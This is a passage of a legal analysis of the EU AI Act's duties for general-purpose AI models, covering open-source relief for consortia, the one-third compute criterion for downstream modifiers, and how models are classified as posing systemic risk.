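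It is unclear whose commercial activity counts when deciding whether a consortium's model qualifies for the open-source relief. Under the coordinated project in the running example, the university is the provider and gives the model away, while the start-up sells hosted access to it. The university should still qualify, because users can still download the model. If the start-up instead sold commercial licences to weights that the university offered only to academics, the project as a whole would be using dual licensing. It would be hard for the university to argue that it keeps the relief because another member collects the money.

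Under the joint release, the start-up sells access for two months before anyone can download the weights. During that time the model is not open-source, so the full duties apply. The duties would probably ease from May, but the documentation is due in March.

A consortium that releases an open-source model without monetising it should still plan on having at least the copyright and data-summary duties. There is an argument that such releases fall outside the AI Act altogether. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* points to the Cyber Resilience Act, whose recitals say that supplying open-source software without monetising it should not count as a commercial activity. If the same were true under the AI Act, such a model would have no provider. But the AI Act's relief for open-source models applies only to models that nobody monetises, so it would then cover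 almost nothing. Lawmakers must therefore have thought that some of these releases were commercial.

### Why systemic-risk models never qualify

Lawmakers justified the relief on the grounds that open models are transparent. Anyone can inspect published weights, so further documentation for the AI Office adds less. That reasoning does not extend to systemic risk, because publishing a model does not show that its provider has tested it for dangerous capabilities or reduced the risks. Recital 112 of the Act adds that the measures needed for compliance may be harder to take after an open release. Once others have downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer withdraw the model by switching off an API.

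A systemic-risk model therefore carries all the duties, including those on documentation and the representative, whatever its licence. Large public projects are already close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training the largest Apertus model took about 63% of that amount, and the running example would reach 78% if the partners used the 400-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier calculation. A consortium that expects lighter duties because it plans an open release could lose that relief through one large round of further training.

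### What to settle before training starts

The partners cannot decide by contract who the provider is, because the Commission and the Court will look at what they actually did. But they can arrange the facts so that the answer is clear, and they can decide who bears the cost between themselves. A consortium agreement should settle at least these points:

1. **The provider.** One member with legal personality takes the role, and it should be the member that will control the release. If the project is large enough to need its own company or foundation, the partners should create it before training, so that it can have the model developed and publish it.
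2. **The first release.** No other member may publish the weights, open an API or share checkpoints outside the group until the provider has released the model. A penalty clause is worth having, since a member that goes first may change who the provider is.
3. **The name.** The provider owns the model's name or has the right to use it. Funders and computing centres can appear in an acknowledgement instead of next to the provider's logo.
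4. **Records.** Each member logs its compute, including any synthetic data it generates, and records where its training data came from. The provider needs a right to these records after the project ends, because the duties last longer than most grants.
5. **The licence and the money.** The members choose the licence together and list the services that each may sell. Otherwise one member's dual licence or registration form could forfeit the relief for the provider.
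6. **A compute limit.** The members estimate the cumulative total before the run and agree on a figure that they will not exceed without a new decision. Somebody has to be responsible for the two-week notification if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP.
7. **Dealing with the AI Office.** One person answers requests, and the members promise to supply what that person needs in time. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models, so questions may start with a user or a member's own staff.
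8. **Fines and claims.** The members agree on how to share them. The agreement should treat liability for damages separately, because a member whose name is on the model may face claims even if it is not the provider.
9. **Later versions.** The members state who may continue training the model, and whether they do so for the provider or for themselves. A member that trains it further on its own account may become the provider of a modified model.

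If the model could pass the systemic-risk threshold, the partners' agreement must also cover how that risk is managed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the code requires a provider to assign: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power, under the oversight of the provider's management bodies. A company can assign these roles to its board and departments, but a consortium may have no management body with authority over all its members, and the people who understand the risks may work for a partner that the provider cannot instruct. The agreement would have to give the provider that authority, including the power to stop a training run on another member's machines.

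## When changing someone else's model makes you a provider

Most companies that work with general-purpose models train somebody else's model further on legal texts, medical notes or a language it handles badly, rather than pre-training their own. Under Recital 97 of the Act, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but lawmakers did not specify how much change that takes or when the company making the change becomes a provider.

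### The principle and the one-third criterion

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It relies on the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

A modifier would find it hard to measure any of these, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion based on compute. A downstream modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The model in the running example took 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

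The other conditions for being a provider still apply. The modifier has to place its version on the EU market, and that version has to be general-purpose. If a company trained the model until it could only transcribe speech, it would have no duties under Chapter V, however much compute it used.

Many popular ways of adapting a model do not change it in this sense. Writing a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or connecting the model to a document search leaves its parameters as they were. Sun and colleagues propose definitions under which these are changes to the system. They describe a Chinese case in which the court blamed the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, for its obscene output, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the app's own components had elicited the behaviour.

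### Why the line moves with the model

The AI Office's April 2025 draft proposed fixed compute thresholds for modifications, regardless of the original model's size. Anyone who used more than roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become a provider. Anyone who used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model would have become a provider of a systemic-risk model. These figures were a third of the draft's thresholds for general-purpose and systemic-risk models, respectively.

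The European Commission switched to a relative line so as to treat large and small models equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed line would let the modifier of a small model use far more data. The formula for training compute makes the point exact. If a dense model keeps its size, the number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels out:

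6 × P × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × P × (original tokens)

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

For the running example, that means more than about 2.7 trillion new tokens. The amount of original training data matters, but the size of the model no longer does. Two of the Commission's unnamed reference models, Model A and Model C, had 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion training tokens, so their thresholds are 1.1 trillion and 12 trillion new tokens. A company that trained each of them on another 2 trillion tokens would become a provider of Model A but not of Model C.

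The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model's properties enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission also expects that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk. These are reasons for a high threshold, but the Commission does not explain why it should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

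### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier can only apply the criterion if it knows the original model's training compute, and it has no right to that figure. A provider must tell companies that build on its model the number of parameters, but the European Commission's FAQ does not list training compute among the required information.

The guidelines therefore contain two fallbacks. They apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it either:

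- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Otherwise, the line is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose a Spanish software firm trains the 30-billion-parameter model on another 500 billion tokens of legal text. This takes 6 × 30 billion × 500 billion, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. If the original provider disclosed the model's training compute, the firm is well below the threshold of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the original provider didn't disclose it and the firm has to use the fallback threshold, the same training takes nearly three times that threshold and makes the firm a provider.

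The second fallback is almost always stricter than the ordinary criterion, because most general-purpose models took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. It is strictest for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and only its developer knows this, a modifier becomes a provider after using about 0.4% of that amount. For models just above 10^25 FLOP, the fallback limit is a hundred times higher.

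Modifiers therefore have good reason to make an estimate, and it may not need to be precise. The Spanish firm only has to show that the original model was trained on at least 1.5 trillion tokens, three times its own 500 billion. A statement by the developer or a credible outside estimate might be enough. A firm closer to the threshold needs to be more careful. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so if the reported figure is 1.44 × 10^24, the true figure could be between 1.0 and 1.9 × 10^24, which puts the true threshold between 3.4 and 6.2 × 10^23.

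In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS advises anyone who modifies a model to record why they remain below the threshold. The Spanish firm's record would consist of its own compute log, the figure it used for the original model's compute, and the source of that figure.

### What a modifier who qualifies must do

Becoming a provider of a modified model is less work than becoming a provider of a new one. Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, for example to adding new data sources to the existing documentation. The duties depend on the class of the original model:

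| Duty | Original is an ordinary model | Original is a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | The modification only | The modification only |
| Copyright policy | Data used in the modification | Data used in the modification |
| Summary of training content | Data used in the modification | Data used in the modification |
| EU representative, if the modifier is outside the EU | Yes | Yes |
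| Notifying the Commission | No, unless the modified model itself reaches 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security | No, with the same exception | Yes |

A modifier that publishes its version of an ordinary model under a free and open-source licence can claim the usual open-source exemptions. If it keeps its version private and sells access, it must document the modification even if the original model was open-source.

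If someone modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become a new provider, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is also a systemic-risk model. The modifier then has all the heavier duties that apply to such models. In the draft guidelines, the AI Office stated that these duties would not be limited to the modification, and that the modifier would have to assess the whole model's risks anew, using whatever information it had about the original. The Commission left that statement out of the final guidelines.

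It probably still describes what the Commission expects. A modifier can document its new data separately from the old, but it cannot test for dangerous capabilities in the new training alone, because those capabilities belong to the finished model. The Commission justifies the duty by saying that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk, which is also a reason for a fresh assessment. This is difficult in practice because the original provider does not have to share its test results with a company that may be a competitor.

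Because the modifier's obligations are limited to the modification, the documentation can also have a gap. If the original provider has until August 2027 to comply but the modifier has to comply at once, then until that date a company that builds on the modified model might receive a description of the new training but nothing about the original model.

### Four cases worked through

The table shows how the final criterion and the April draft apply to the Spanish firm's change, with and without a figure for the original model, and to two much larger changes.

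| Original compute (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Share of original | Line (FLOP) | Provider under the guidelines? | Provider under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 × 10^24, known | 9 × 10^22 | 6% | 4.8 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 1.44 × 10^24, neither known nor possible to estimate | 9 × 10^22 | Unknown to the modifier | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 × 10^26, known | 10^26 | 20% | 1.7 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
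| 8 × 10^24, known | 2.5 × 10^24 | 31% | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | Yes |

In the third case, the modifier uses ten times the compute at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Training its own model with the same 10^26 FLOP would give it the heaviest duties in Chapter V, but the criterion indicates that it has none because it modified somebody else's larger model. The relative threshold works well for comparing models with different numbers of parameters, but it also rises with the training compute of the most advanced models, and a fifth more training on one of those could add considerable capability. The modifier should not rely on the criterion alone, since the underlying test is still whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

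In the fourth case, neither the original model nor the modification reaches 10^25 FLOP, but together they come to 1.05 × 10^25. Under the AI Office's draft rule, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute passed the threshold and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The reason was that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, so any such risk in the modified model would go unexamined.

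The European Commission dropped that rule. But the cumulative count of training compute still includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from, so the modified model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is therefore presumed under Article 51(2) to have high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, nobody has to assess this systemic-risk model, because the modifier's compute is below the one-third threshold and the original provider was not involved in the change.

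A court would probably try to avoid that result. Crossing the Act's threshold is good evidence of a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the modifier a provider under the Commission's principle, whatever the modification's share of the original model's training compute. Also, unlike the guidelines, the Act is binding on the modifier. A company in this position should expect to be treated as the provider of a systemic-risk model.

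The gap is narrow for a single modification, because one that uses at most a third of the original model's training compute can take the total past 10^25 FLOP only if the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24. The gap widens when several companies modify a model in turn.

### Small changes that add up

The Commission refers to the compute used for "the modification" and does not say whether a company that modifies a model several times has to add up the compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this gap and advises modifiers to keep a running total, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission counts compute over a model's whole life. This advice is sound, because if each round of training counted separately, a company could avoid the criterion by dividing one long run into short ones.

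Suppose the Spanish firm adds 500 billion tokens every quarter. After five quarters it has used 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP and is still below the threshold. The sixth quarter brings the total to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which makes the firm a provider if compute is counted cumulatively. Its duties should then cover the data from all six rounds, so it needs to keep records from the beginning.

The outcome is less clear when a different company makes each change. If no company's change exceeds a third of the original compute, none becomes a provider, and arguably no new model is created. Each could then measure its change against the same original 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP and add up to 4.8 × 10^23. Eighteen successive companies would take the model past 10^25. If each company may instead count its predecessors' training as part of the original, the amount it can add grows by a third each time, and seven companies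 could take the model past 10^25. The draft's rule on combined compute would have made the last company in either chain a provider, as long as it could be expected to know the earlier figures.

### Merging and distillation

Some changes take very little computation but incorporate a great deal that someone else has already done. For example, a company can merge two networks with the same architecture in minutes by averaging their weights. The compute used to train all the merged weights counts towards the cumulative total, but the European Commission doesn't say whether it also counts as part of the modification when the result is an ordinary model.

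If the compute used to train the added network counts, the outcome depends on which network is treated as the original. Suppose a company merges the model in the running example, which took 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, with an independently trained network that took 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The merger adds 14% to the compute of the larger network, which does not make the company a provider, but 720% to that of the smaller one, which does. If the added network's compute does not count, no merger would meet the criterion. Counting it and treating the larger network as the original seems the most reasonable approach, but a company that merges two networks of similar size should assume that it is a provider.

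In distillation, a company trains a student network to imitate somebody else's model. If the student starts from random parameters, the company has developed a new model, and the one-third criterion does not apply. The company is the provider if the student is general-purpose and the company places it on the market.

More often, the company takes an existing small model and trains it on text generated by a much stronger one. This is a modification of the small model, and the strong model's training compute does not count. For a small model like the Commission's Model D, with about 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, training on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's worked solutions would take less than 0.1% of the original compute. A distilled model of about this size outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo in the generality tests described earlier, so a modifier can gain a lot of capability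 while staying far below the compute threshold.

### Whose modification it is

The criterion applies only to companies that are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. If the provider hires a contractor to train its model further, the result is a later version of the same model and the contractor has no duties under Chapter V, even if it uses more compute than the original training run.

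This gives a modifier near the threshold a reason to describe itself as a contractor. For a model released before August 2025, the arrangement would also preserve the 2027 deadline. The Commission gives no test for when a company acts on a provider's behalf, but the facts that identify the provider of a commissioned model, such as who owns the weights, should help. A company that picks its own data, pays for its own training and sells the result to its own customers is not acting on a provider's behalf, even if its contract says it is.

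The provider of a modified model is harder to identify when the fine-tuning happens through an API. The customer uploads examples, the original provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the customised version but never receives the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission says this should be assessed case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

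On that view, the original provider is usually the one modifying its model, so the customised version belongs to that model's lifecycle and the customer is not a modifier. The counterargument is that the customer chooses the data and the purpose, and the provider may have promised not to look at either. But the provider can inspect the training job, refuse it or withdraw the result, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over its customers' modifications. The provider is therefore in a much better position to manage the risk.

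The compute threshold will seldom decide these cases. Even under the stricter fallback, a customer would have to train a 30-billion-parameter model on more than 185 billion tokens to cross it, far more than most customers would upload. Control over the weights matters more in deciding who must account for the customised versions. If the original provider is responsible for them, a company with thousands of API customers has to consider thousands of variants in its documentation and, for a systemic-risk model, in its risk assessment.

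### Who answers for changes below the line

The guidelines do not specify who, if anyone, has to keep the model's documentation accurate when a separate company makes a smaller change. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the modified version. It therefore recommends that providers' licences require prompt reports of any fine-tuning, grant audit rights, limit permitted changes, and require payment of the costs and fines that a modification causes.

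This reading is hard to accept for models that anyone can download. The developer will often not know who has modified its model, and the Commission's lifecycle rule covers only development by the provider or on its behalf. Orrick warns that adding its terms to an open licence could also make the developer lose the open-source relief. More likely, nobody has duties under Chapter V for a small change by an outsider. The company that made the change may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, and may be liable for damage under other laws.

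Lawyers also disagree about what happens when the company releases its version under its own name. Orrick thinks the Blue Guide may make the company the provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reach a similar conclusion by analogy with Article 25, under which a company that puts its name on somebody else's high-risk AI system becomes its provider. In their view, a firm that called its version of GPT-4 "PromptCompany-GPT" would become a provider, but one that chose "UnicornGPT" would not, because that name doesn't suggest that the firm helped develop the model.

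CMS takes the opposite view. In its example, a company that modestly tunes a model, builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot under its own brand is still only the provider of a system. CMS's reading fits the text better. Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model, or had it developed, as well as put its name on it. The Commission also says a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, and renaming a model does not change what it can do.

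### Cheap changes and large risks

The main objection to the criterion is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risks. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning made a model behave in significantly different and unexpected ways. They conclude that no formal measure, whether compute, dataset size or the number of parameters changed, can separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* also names fine-tuning as a possible loophole.

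Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that further trains a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original provider did not make the change, and the organisation uses far less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider. A chatbot is also not a high-risk system under the Act merely because it is hateful. So nobody would have to evaluate the modified model or reduce its risks.

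They propose to keep the compute threshold and add a short structured review of what could go wrong, called consequence scanning. It comes from a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the review found major new risks. Training on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, but training on data with a known bias would not. A modifier would have the heavier duties only if the change affected systemic risk.

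The proposal is more convincing for systemic-risk models than for ordinary ones. Under it, a company that trained an ordinary model on news reports would become a provider if the model then accused real people of crimes. But its duties would be documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, none of which would require it to stop the false accusations. For a systemic-risk model, provider status would at least bring a duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The review would also add work for a very large number of small companies, and "major" risk is no easier to define than "significant" change.

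Hacker and Holweg were responding to the April draft. They describe its threshold as a third of the compute used for the original model, which the Commission later adopted, but the draft set fixed thresholds. Their objection applies more strongly to the final text, which has higher thresholds in nearly every case. The final text also lacks the draft's rule on combined compute, which they had praised for preventing companies from splitting up development to avoid the heavier duties.

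The European Commission presents the high bar as deliberate. It says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that it wants the vast majority of developers to build on existing models without excessive burden. In the guidelines, it also calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to meet it as they use more compute. In the draft, the AI Office went further and assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk, but the Commission did not repeat that assumption.

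It could also point out that the guidelines' criterion is only indicative, so a modification that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. It could add that the Commission justifies the threshold for systemic-risk models on the grounds that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of larger changes. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should allow for them in its own risk assessment, including the possibility that others will weaken its safeguards.

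Neither feature fully answers the objection. The Commission says explicitly that the definition of a general-purpose model has exceptions in both directions. It doesn't say this about modifications, and the FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those above one third. A small company that reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it has nothing to check. The original provider can do little about a modification once it has published the weights, even if it foresaw the risk.

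### Detecting a new model by its behaviour

Another option is to measure how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a regulator might do this. It is another of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

They first consider borrowing the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, under which a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. They reject this because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and because developers cannot reliably predict how a network will behave after training on data they have not seen.

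Their preferred method uses the generality tests described earlier. The evaluator scores the original and the modified model in each of the four domains and adds up the differences, treating gains and losses alike. Suppose the original scores 3.5 in every domain and the modified model scores 3.6, 3.6, 3.5 and 4.5. The distance between them is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 1.0, or 1.2. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, the modified model counts as new.

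Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this sum over other measures of distance because it suits a series of small changes. If a second modification raises the last score by another 0.4, the total distance from the original is 1.6, the sum of the two steps. The steps add up this way only if each ability keeps changing in the same direction. If the second modification takes the last score back to 3.5, the distance falls to 0.2, even though the modifiers have used more compute.

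The second method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the study uses a score called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means the two always agree with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, which an outside tester may not be able to obtain.

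The two methods can give different results. A modified model might do much better on the hardest questions but answer the rest as before, so that its ability changes a lot even though few of its answers do. It might also get different questions right while its ability scores stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model, and because a comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

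That choice limits how well the method can detect cheap, risky modifications, because the scores measure what a model can do and not what it tends to do. If a modification made a model more likely to help with harmful requests, its scores might not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that to future work.

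Testing every modified model would also be a burden, so they consider measures that take less work: the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change. Compute is available for most kinds of modification, but they mark it as not applicable to quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision. How much a given amount of compute changes behaviour also depends on the technique. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with much less compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. A single compute threshold for all modifications is therefore bound to be too high for some and too low for others.

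To find out how well a stand-in works, they suggest applying one technique at a time to several models, at different strengths, and checking whether the strength predicts the change in scores. For quantisation, they would store models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits and test each version. They ran no experiments and propose no threshold, which they regard as a policy choice, so the study offers no evidence for or against the one-third threshold. Researchers could use the same procedure to gather some by further training a set of models with 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% of their original compute and looking at where the scores begin to change.

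## How a model is classified as having systemic risk

The provider of a general-purpose model, whether it built the model or modified somebody else's, must find out which tier of duties applies. In the running example, the company's 30-billion-parameter model took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the cumulative count, less than a sixth of the 10^25 threshold, so it appears to fall in the lower tier. But the Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong there.

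### The two routes in Article 51

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model also qualifies if the Commission decides, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

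Article 51(1)(a) calls for technical tools, indicators and benchmarks to evaluate a model's capabilities, which the European Commission is to specify in delegated acts. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, contains no benchmarks. The only working test is the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

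This leaves a gap for efficient developers. If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP matched the best models in the world, it would have high-impact capabilities under the definition, and on a literal reading of Article 52(1) its provider would have to notify the European Commission. But the Commission says on its help site that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it, or to meet the safety and security duties, unless it has designated their model. It therefore has to find such models itself.

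### Notifying the Commission

Suppose the company plans a successor with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate starts the two-week notification period. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models and lets the provider start talking to the Office, according to Recital 112, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*.

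In the notice, the European Commission wants only the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. A company that uses more than a third of the original compute to modify a model with high-impact capabilities has to send the same information. No other event currently triggers the duty to notify.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

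Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider would have to support this with benchmark results or, before training, with forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its training data and techniques, the tools it will use and the length of input it can handle.

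The Commission weighs this evidence together with the compute, including how far the model exceeds the threshold. The successor would exceed it by only a fifth, which helps the provider's case. A provider that trained its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would find it much harder to make that case.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission has set a high standard. Under its guidelines, the Commission considers whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 requires only "sufficiently substantiated" arguments and does not use the word "manifestly". That word appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, which has a very similar procedure for contesting a company's status as a "gatekeeper". A provider that lost could reasonably argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission had applied a stricter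 test than lawmakers adopted for AI models.

Another difficulty is that the Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, which may come nearly a year before the model is finished. A model that matches the best available when its developer plans it might look ordinary by the time it is released. But the Commission says on its help site that it may consider new information after the notification, so a provider could submit forecasts first and test results later.

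Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its response. It must also give reasons for its final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the provider's duties continue to apply while it contests the classification. A small developer could spend months paying for adversarial testing and incident reporting before learning that it did not need to do either.

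If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the original information turns out to be misleading or seriously incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### Why safeguards don't count

In the European Commission's view, a model that is among the most advanced still poses systemic risks even if its provider argues that existing or planned safeguards make it harmless, and the provider must continue to assess and mitigate those risks. The safeguards can help the provider meet its duties under Article 55, but they don't remove them.

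This position makes sense because, if safeguards took a model out of the upper tier, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. It could later weaken a filter and would have to notify the Commission again only once it knew there would be a substantial change.

The distinction between a safeguard and a characteristic of the model is less clear. For example, a provider might remove dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. This reduces risk but also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities. The provider should probably present the removal as evidence of lower capability, backed by test results. Even then, the model could match the most advanced models in everything else.

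### Designation under Annex XIII

Under the second route, the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 52(4) refers to alerts about a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

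Annex XIII, which the law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists what the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the training compute, or other indications of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- (d) the kinds of input and output, the state of the art for each kind, and specific types of data such as biological sequences
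- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market
- (g) the number of registered end users

The Act does not assign weights to these criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for models that power AI agents.

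Criterion (f) is the only one with a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users but combines it with a minimum of 45 million monthly end users. Annex XIII has no end-user threshold.

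If the company in the running example sold API access to 12,000 registered European businesses, its existing model would meet the presumption. The Commission would then have a strong basis for designating the model, because Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact. The model would not become a systemic-risk model automatically, and the company would not have to report its number of customers, since the duty to notify concerns only the first route.

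The presumption would be harder to apply if 12,000 businesses downloaded the model's weights without registering. It is also unclear how to count users if the company sold the model to one software firm that built it into an accounting program with 12,000 business customers. Those customers have registered for the program but may not know which model it contains.

### When the heavier duties begin and end

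The start date depends on how the model entered the upper tier:

| What happens | When the heavier duties apply |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission and doesn't contest the classification | From the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| The provider contests the classification and loses | From the same moment, without a pause |
| The provider contests the classification and wins | From the same moment until the Commission informs it of the decision |
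| The provider fails to notify, and the Commission designates the model | From the moment the model met the condition, with a possible fine |
| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | From the moment it informs the provider |

The compute presumption applies only once a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. The successor would reach that point about five-sixths of the way through its training, possibly months after the notification. Waiting until then to think about risk would be unwise, because the duty to assess it covers the model's whole lifecycle.

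A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed since the decision. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Because the reasons must be new, a provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start would have to challenge the decision before the EU courts instead, normally within two months.

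### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities. A systemic risk has to:

- be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models
- have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
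- be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example through the products that companies build on a model

Some legal scholars disagree with the Commission about whether a model must also meet this definition to be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as a systemic-risk model from the moment it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. Otherwise, they write, all of the most advanced models would count, even one that could not cause systemic harm because, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails.

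The wording of Article 51 supports the Commission's position. A model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets either condition, and neither condition requires the model to meet the definition of systemic risk. Under Recital 111, too, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act's structure also supports this position. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess those risks, so it would be odd if somebody had to complete much of that assessment before the duty could begin.

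Hacker and colleagues' best argument rests on Article 52(2), which allows a provider to show that a model does not present systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". If the requirement is high-impact capabilities, lawmakers must have thought that a model could have them without posing systemic risk. The European Commission accepts this in principle and distinguishes arguments about a model's capabilities from arguments about its risks.

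The best way to reconcile these provisions is to treat a model's capabilities as enough for classification unless the provider proves that the model poses no systemic risk. On this view, the provider has to invoke the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). If meeting that definition were a further condition for classification, a provider could claim that its duties had never begun because nobody had established the risk.

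The disagreement about guardrails remains, because the Commission refuses to accept the argument that Hacker and colleagues give as an example. The Commission doesn't say which other arguments could succeed for one of the most advanced models. A provider might argue that harm cannot spread at scale because it supplies the model to only three customers. But restricting access is also a common way to reduce risk, so the Commission might treat it as a safeguard.

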